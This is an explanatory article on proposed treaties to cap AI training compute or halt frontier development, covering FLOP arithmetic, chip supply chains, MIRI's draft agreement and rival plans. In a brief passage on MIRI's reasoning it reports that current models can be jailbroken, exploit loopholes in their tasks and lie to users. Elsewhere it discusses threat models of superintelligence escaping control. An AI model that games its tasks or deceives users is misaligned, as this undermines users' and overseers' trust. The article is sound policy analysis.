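# Proposals to Cap AI Training Compute or Halt Frontier AI Development by Treaty

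## What training compute is and what a cap would limit

A compute cap forbids anyone from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, or from gathering more than a set concentration of the chips that do the computing. Since 2023, campaigners and research groups have proposed writing such a cap into an international treaty. Some ask for a halt to the development of more capable general AI. Most proponents fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect companies to build it before anyone knows how to make it pursue the aims its developers intend. Opponents doubt that computation is a good measure of danger, or that governments could enforce a limit on it, and they point to the medical, scientific and economic gains that a limit might delay. No treaty of this kind exists. Current laws that mention training compute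 use it to identify developers who must give regulators information or take precautions, and they do not limit the size of a training run.

### From chips to FLOP

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training starts with random weights. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software compares the prediction with the real text. The software then calculates how to change each weight slightly to improve the prediction, makes those changes, and moves on to the next stretch.

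Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Engineers often estimate a model's total by counting six FLOP for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, two for making the prediction and about four for correcting the weights. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. Estimates for two openly released models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, are roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute, so a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP allows a thousand times as much as a limit of 10²⁴.

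FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or data center, while FLOP measures the total computation a training run has used by the time it ends. Some authors confusingly write the speed as FLOPS. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) treat the total as a rough guide to what a model may be able to do, and the speed as a guide to what a group of connected chips could train. A rule about totals therefore applies to a training run, while a rule about speed applies to a data center's hardware, however it is being used.

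Some proposals state speed limits directly in FLOP/s. Others measure hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The same chip runs about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. To keep developers from shrinking their totals through their choice of format, this draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

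Speed turns into a total once we know how long the chips run and how much of their top speed they achieve. That share is the utilization, and it falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues work the sum for 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic:

chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds = total FLOP

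16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 630,000 ≈ 10²²

The 630,000 seconds equal 7.3 days. The same 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and 10²⁷ in about four months. This is why a treaty might limit both the number of chips and the total compute. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, so that someone with unmonitored chips would need an impractically long time to reach the forbidden total.

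Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or running them for longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training times. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Developers publish few figures, so outsiders have to estimate the rest.

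### Training, post-training and inference

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. Post-training is any later training, such as training on examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights toward whatever scored well. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It does not change the weights, but it also uses computation, often on the same kinds of chip.

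A cap on training compute does not limit inference unless a separate rule does. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, even those trained with more compute than it would allow for a new one. A rule on chips would cover much more activity than a rule on training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The total share for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta was probably still under half. Much of the hardware that inspectors would have to monitor therefore belongs to, or serves, people who are not training frontier models (the most capable general models of their day).

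The distinction between the stages has become more important as developers have shifted their effort toward post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the same international report finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, which a cap on pre-training alone would not cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses pre-training as its test case because policy already focused on it, but warns that later agreements might have to cover post-training or inference.

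The drafts that do cover post-training count it in different ways. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for it, which also applies to any training of models that predate the treaty. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, uses a cumulative total in its technical appendixes. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the model it started from. A distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, has the larger model's total added to its own.

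If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²³ to train a small one that learns from it, the small model counts as slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP under Aguirre's method, which includes the large model's training. Counting only the small model's own training run would give 10²³, a thousand times less. Two treaties with the same numerical cap could therefore permit quite different models if they count compute differently.

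### Why the proposals regulate chips

Most people who want a cap would rather limit what AI systems can do. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. They can, however, estimate the FLOP before they start. The cost of a run also rises with its FLOP (around a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP), so nobody is likely to cross a high limit by accident. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

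Compute is also much easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone who holds a copy can duplicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need bulky hardware at physical sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders have some chance of detecting them. 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Governments can deny people chips through export controls and licenses, and the operations used in a training run can be counted.

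Then there is the supply chain, which is very narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe its chokepoints:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory.
- Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce all the high-bandwidth memory.

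An inspector who could watch these few companies would see nearly every new AI chip as it is made. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. But inspectors would still have to find the chips already in circulation, which number 20.2 million worldwide by a count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

It is less certain how long the chokepoints will last. Koopmanschap and Barten think the industry is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, while Ansari thinks the time left to use the chokepoints is shrinking. These views are compatible because they concern different tasks. Chips can be tracked from the factory with existing methods, but Ansari is mainly concerned with devices inside the chips that would meter or restrict their use. Ansari cites an estimate that these devices would take 18 months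 to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If a treaty depended on them, the supply chain could be less concentrated by the time they were ready.

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the amount needed for a given ability, and MIRI itself describes the relation between FLOP and risk as uncertain. The proposals regulate compute because governments can gain control of it in time.

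### Thresholds, ceilings and halts

The effect of a compute threshold depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. The mildest rules impose duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs, and on computing clusters with high-speed networking that were faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Both rules relied on figures from the developers or cloud companies themselves. Ansari notes that neither jurisdiction set up an independent technical means of checking them.

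A ceiling bans any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, even if the developer reports the run, holds a license or has a safety plan. Drafters usually set a lower threshold as well. Runs below the threshold are unrestricted, and runs between it and the ceiling need permission or monitoring.

A halt restricts research as well as compute, because AI also improves through better methods, which a compute cap does not limit. The MIRI draft therefore combines its cap with a ban on research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. People often call both a cap and a halt a "pause", but a cap alone would let a laboratory keep looking for ways to get more out of the permitted compute, while a halt would make much of that work illegal.

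Ceilings and halts both rely on a fixed limit, also called a bright line or bounding rule, that nobody may cross whatever benefit they expect. The alternative is case-by-case judgment, in which a regulator weighs the likely benefits and risks of each planned run and decides whether to allow it. This lets the regulator consider facts that a numerical limit leaves out, such as whether a model is meant for protein design or for general use. It also requires a regulator who understands the risks and can withstand pressure from a developer with billions of dollars at stake. A fixed limit requires less expertise and independence from the regulator, but it will forbid some harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones.

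Any compute threshold is partly arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute that supports thresholds, concedes that crossing "some talismanic number" usually brings no clear change of category, but notes that governments set numerical thresholds for continuous quantities anyway. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from arms control, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for disputes over interpretation than a word like "dangerous".

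A fixed limit can still be revised. In the MIRI draft, a technical body can change the thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approves it. Aguirre's proposed agency could lower its limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if safety guarantees became strong enough. An individual developer cannot exceed the limit by arguing that a particular run is worth it, although the MIRI draft would let the technical body authorize larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

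Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements and found that four state thresholds. One of the four is *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's reading, with two qualifications. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny, so its place among the prohibitions is debatable. Aguirre's speed ceiling applies to running models, not to training them.

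| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Rule for post-training | Speed forbidden above | Training licensed, registered or monitored above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none stated | none stated | none stated | none stated |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | forbidden above 10²³ FLOP | none stated | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
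| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | license for changes that increase capability | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | counts toward the training total | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

There are now four positions in the debate over such numbers. Supporters of a halt want to stop below today's frontier and restrict research as well. Supporters of a high ceiling would set a fixed cap much higher and license the larger runs beneath it. A third group wants restrictions that begin, tighten or relax in response to test results and incidents, or that slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The fourth wants no cap.

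## Halting below today's frontier: Yudkowsky's call and MIRI's draft agreement

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article on March 29, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

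Under Yudkowsky's plan, governments would shut down large clusters of chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute. He did not propose a number for the cap. He was tempted to allow one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and without any text from the internet, but he would have dropped it if it made a deal harder to reach.

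He also wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky denied this in notes he added over the next two days. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and meant that member countries should strike with conventional weapons even if the data center's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should announce this in advance, so that no government would build a forbidden cluster expecting the others to back down. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

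### Why supporters want to stop early

Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky argues that this cannot work for AI smarter than people, where the first critical attempt has to succeed because a serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A six-month pause would change very little on that timescale.

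MIRI spent much of its existence working on the alignment problem. It now believes that nobody will solve the problem before the leading companies build superintelligence, and it works to stop them from building it. Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, attribute this pessimism to how AI models are made. An automated process sets a model's billions of weights, so developers cannot debug its behavior line by line as they would hand-written code. Researchers also cannot reliably tell from the weights why a model made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

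As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that companies have not solved much easier problems. Users can still "jailbreak" models, or get them to produce output that the developer tried to prevent. Models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that current training does not reliably produce the behavior developers want, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues do not try to prove that it would. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

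Scher and colleagues think that waiting for clearer signs of danger would make governments' job much harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models. If the model can do AI research, it may also find more efficient algorithms that make limits on hardware less useful. By then, companies will have sold more chips to more countries, and some governments may have built large secret data centers, which the drafters think probably did not exist in 2025.

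Stopping only the most cautious developers would also not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Individual researchers face the same problem. Yudkowsky says many of them expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would carry on without them.

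Supporters argue that a halt would also benefit people who do not fear losing control of a superintelligence, because it would allow time to deal with other dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three alongside loss of control: misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a few people use AI to make their power permanent.

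### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

By 2025 a milder version of the demand had gained much wider support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on October 22 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had organized a public appeal. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the step.

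The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter counted eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2026 the total had reached 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

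The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the launch announcement, gives the main results. 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to count everyone who did not choose the unregulated option, including people who may have wanted only modest rules, so the 64% is a better measure of support for the statement.

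The statement does not mention a compute limit, an inspectorate or a penalty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought no reasonable version would pause AI development or affect it much over the next few years. On that reading, developers could continue until a project had a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way of putting the statement into practice, but the agreement would stop development far sooner, and signing the statement does not amount to endorsing it.

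### The draft agreement: who decides and what it bans

The MIRI draft appeared in November 2025 and has fifteen articles, many modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under Article I, members may not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Nobody knows how close a particular advance would bring the world to superintelligence, so the article also bans activities that "materially advance" toward it. Members must not obstruct reasonable efforts to stop such work in countries that have not joined.

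Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability directly, so the draft treats any unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

Article III puts the agreement under an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules. The two countries could admit others to the council or invite them to its discussions, but would not have to. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries lead AI development and that nearly all others would probably follow them. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from,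 could make a separate arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Article IV sets the cap, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The lower limit also covers further training of older models. By mid-2025 developers had made between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from making large changes to the models.

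A developer who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only whitelisted methods, so that nobody could benefit from forbidden research. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the copies looked worrying.

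These rules would reach quite small projects. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, but at $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of that size would cost about $10,000. A French university laboratory planning a slightly more expensive run would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

### Controlling the chips

Articles V to VII are meant to keep people from training larger models in secret. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. If a small cluster had to move to a larger site, its owner could use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working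 until officials certified its destruction.

The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. On the assumptions set out earlier, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100s would reach the ban in 117 days, and 1,000 in less than 12. They expect inspectors to find large sites easily but to have real trouble finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips. They chose 16 partly because very few private individuals own that many, and they suggest that the technical body might later have to lower the limit to eight. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other, or work together on a task, so that owners can't divide a large cluster on paper.

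Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other with the technical body's approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council. The stricter rule is there because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

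Article VII covers how the chips are used. Running existing models would remain legal, and inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. One possible method is to slow the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a model does. If inspectors could not tell how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

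The drafters did not try to control what existing models do, because in August 2025 they saw no clear sign that these models could contribute much to creating superintelligence. This is among the parts of the draft that have become outdated fastest, because AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. A treaty that took effect today might also have to monitor inference, which Scher and colleagues warned would be harder and might be impossible.

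### The research restrictions

Yudkowsky wanted to lower the compute ceiling as algorithms improved. The MIRI team thinks this would not work for long. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments trying to hold AI abilities constant would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²² within four years, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better algorithms.

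The restrictions apply to four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training across many unmonitored sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled activities under supervision, but members could not fund, publish, teach or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

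Projects would often be hard to place on one side of the line. A new training method for protein models, for example, might also produce a better chatbot. The draft leaves such cases to a Research Controls division within the technical body, which could also move the boundary as the field changes. This would give a few officials wide power over a whole science, and the text would give researchers little advance guidance on what was safe to study.

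Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point to precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information on certain nuclear subjects secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Their agreement suggests that scientists are willing to accept limits, but Article VIII would close most of the work at the center of a field rather than just particular experiments.

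Article IX would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalize violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might work on a new approach without anyone noticing. The draft also suggests that governments could help researchers who lose their jobs, as an international center did in the 1990s when it found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills to other weapons programs.

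### Violations, reviews and withdrawal

Article X relies mostly on the members' own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum, for evidence of cheating. Once the council had approved a visit to a suspicious site, the country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which is one reason the draft protects both countries' independent monitoring.

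Article XI gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or require the country to give up hardware. Article XII is a more carefully worded version of Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy the project's facilities inside or outside the coalition, and the council would review its action afterward.

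The remaining articles cover how the agreement would be kept up to date and how a country could leave it. Under Article XIII, the technical body could test new models that developers had trained within the limits, to see whether AI was improving despite the ban. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years and lets the council amend the text by consensus. Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the remaining members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

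### Why the line lies below existing models

The draft would ban models weaker than those that people already use safely. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow, gpt-oss-120B about five times, and the largest training runs more than a hundred times. MIRI does not believe that any of the models on the market when it wrote the draft could cause the kind of catastrophe it fears. It set the limit this low because, it argues, nobody knows how much further developers can go before a model does.

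The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. "Scaling laws" relate compute to a model's errors in predicting text, but no one knows what error rate corresponds to the ability to automate AI research or overpower humanity. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

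There were also signs in 2025 that AI might be close to a dangerous level of capability. Some AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies. MIRI therefore wanted to set the limit some way below the frontier.

Some of that margin would disappear before the agreement took effect, which the institute imagined would take one or two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce what took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the institute wrote. That range includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. On this estimate, the limit would let developers build models about as good as those two, even though it looks severe beside the models of 2025.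 The institute thinks recent progress has been faster than the estimate, in which case developers could build better ones.

Arms control offers precedents for limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft is more lenient in one respect, since people could keep using existing AI models that exceed its limit.

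The fog analogy is a good argument for caution, but it would support a limit of 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP just as well as 10²⁴. The drafters call their numbers guesses. They are betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that nobody can build it with 10²² FLOP, the amount allowed without supervision, even after some illegal research. If either bet is wrong, the agreement would fail to prevent superintelligence, which is its main task. It would also be a mistake to set both limits far lower than necessary, because the world would give up useful AI without becoming any safer.

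### From the book's treaty to the 2026 summary

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. The earlier draft, which is on the book's website, has the same purpose and much of the same wording, but would create a more conventional international organization.

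| | Book's draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Approval of an inspection at a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Main responsibility for verification | A new International Superintelligence Agency | American and Chinese monitoring, with a technical body to coordinate |
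| Funding | All members | Council members |
| Largest cluster outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents, with an added limit on memory |
| List of approved training methods | None | Required for monitored runs |

The annotations describe 16 H100s as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, which implies a limit of eight. The change in governance matters more. Under the book's draft, other countries could outvote the United States or China and send inspectors to either. Neither is likely to accept that. The November version gives both a veto, which probably makes them more likely to sign, but other countries would have much less reason to think the agreement fair, and either power could refuse to be inspected.

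MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement keeps all the numerical limits. It describes the agreement more openly as a bilateral deal that other countries would join later, and acknowledges that the council might never have more than two members. It also says more about how governments might come to want such a deal. They might act after an alarming accident or near miss, under pressure from a popular movement, or because more officials had come to understand the danger.

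Governments could adopt either version in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a path that starts with the United States and China jointly promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. After that they would negotiate limits, test inspection methods on each other, and bring the full agreement into force. The last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely.

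### Lifting the halt

MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades, but does not want it to be permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for lifting it than those in the Future of Life Institute's statement. Alignment researchers should first have a record of several years of solving problems, and there should be a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Further development should take place in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Political leaders might add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

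Critics who favor a slow, supervised advance reply that this is a list of hopes with no plan for fulfilling them. They think a halt of 20 or 30 years would probably collapse when a government changed its mind or a company evaded the rules. The race would then resume, possibly with more competitors. Some have run war games in which such agreements often broke down.

The same dispute surrounds "Plan S", the name for a global shutdown in the 2026 debate over *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Under the alternative, "Plan A", governments would let AI become more capable in stages and use each generation of models to help with safety research. Supporters of Plan A think the MIRI draft would waste much of the time it gained, because its research ban would keep safety researchers from studying the more powerful systems they need to understand.

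Defenders of the halt answer that the council can change the limits whenever developers present a convincing case that a larger system would be safe. A safety team that needed to run a large experiment could ask for an exception under Article IV. But if the council approved larger and larger systems on the basis of such safety cases, the halt would gradually become very similar to Plan A.

The two camps disagree about what evidence they would need before going further. Supporters of Plan A would continue if tests showed that people could contain a model and get useful work out of it, even if they did not fully trust it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They argue that a model weak enough to contain may not be able to solve the alignment problem, and that one that could solve it may be too dangerous to build.

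The draft therefore contains a procedure for ending the halt but no criteria for when to use it. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other had decided it was safe to resume. The country that wanted to resume could wait, or it could give notice and withdraw. If it withdrew, the remaining parties would have to decide whether to enforce the terms of withdrawal against a nuclear power.

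## A high fixed ceiling with licenses below it: the 2023 treaty draft, A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

Very few AI projects need nearly as much compute as a frontier model, so some campaigners want a compute ceiling that only the largest developers could reach, with licenses for large training runs below it and no new rules for anyone else. In *Taking control*, a policy paper for the campaign group ControlAI, Miotti (2023) traces the risk of extinction to "scaling", which means building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most useful AI research, such as software that detects cancer, does not depend on scaling.

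In *Keep the Future Human* (current version March 2025), Aguirre (2023) wants companies to keep building "Tool AI", along with general assistants that people can control, and thinks society would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. His example of Tool AI is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to train. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real drawback.

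This approach works only if nobody can build superintelligence beneath the ceiling. MIRI, which put its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, would not accept the risk that someone could do so under a ceiling of 10²⁷. Aguirre thinks that unless a compute limit was quite low, it would probably not prevent a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work. He therefore relies on licenses and lawsuits to control what developers build under the ceiling.

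### The 2023 treaty draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and the policy researcher Akash Wasil (2023), proposes that countries ban AI systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between that and a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. The revised version of September 2025 keeps both numbers. The moratorium threshold is no higher than the cap MIRI later chose, but the draft has the same structure as the plans with higher ceilings.

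The 2023 treaty draft is stricter than MIRI's agreement in one respect, because it bans possessing and using AI above the cap as well as developing it, with no exception for existing models. That would make dozens of models illegal, including some that anyone can download. The draft also forbids AGI regardless of how much compute it takes, and defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Today's best models arguably fit that description.

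Between the two thresholds, developers would have to show that they use safeguards such as security rules, outside audits and numerical risk assessments. *Taking control* goes further and puts the whole burden of proof on the developer, as governments do with nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, limits the added cancer risk for people living near a reactor to 0.1%. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to prove that a model is safe in this way.

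If governments demanded such proof from the danger threshold upward, they would have to refuse every application until someone worked out how to provide it. The ban would then in effect begin at 10²¹ FLOP, about $1,000 of computing at 2025 prices. That is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that most AI development could continue as before.

The treaty draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so inspectors would need a rule for converting those operations into 32-bit equivalents.

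Miotti defends the 10²⁴ figure, which *Taking control* describes as around the size of ChatGPT, by citing signs that AGI might be close. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. These are reasons to impose a cap soon, but they do not justify any particular number. Moravec's prediction also concerns processing speed, which cannot be compared directly with the total compute used in training.

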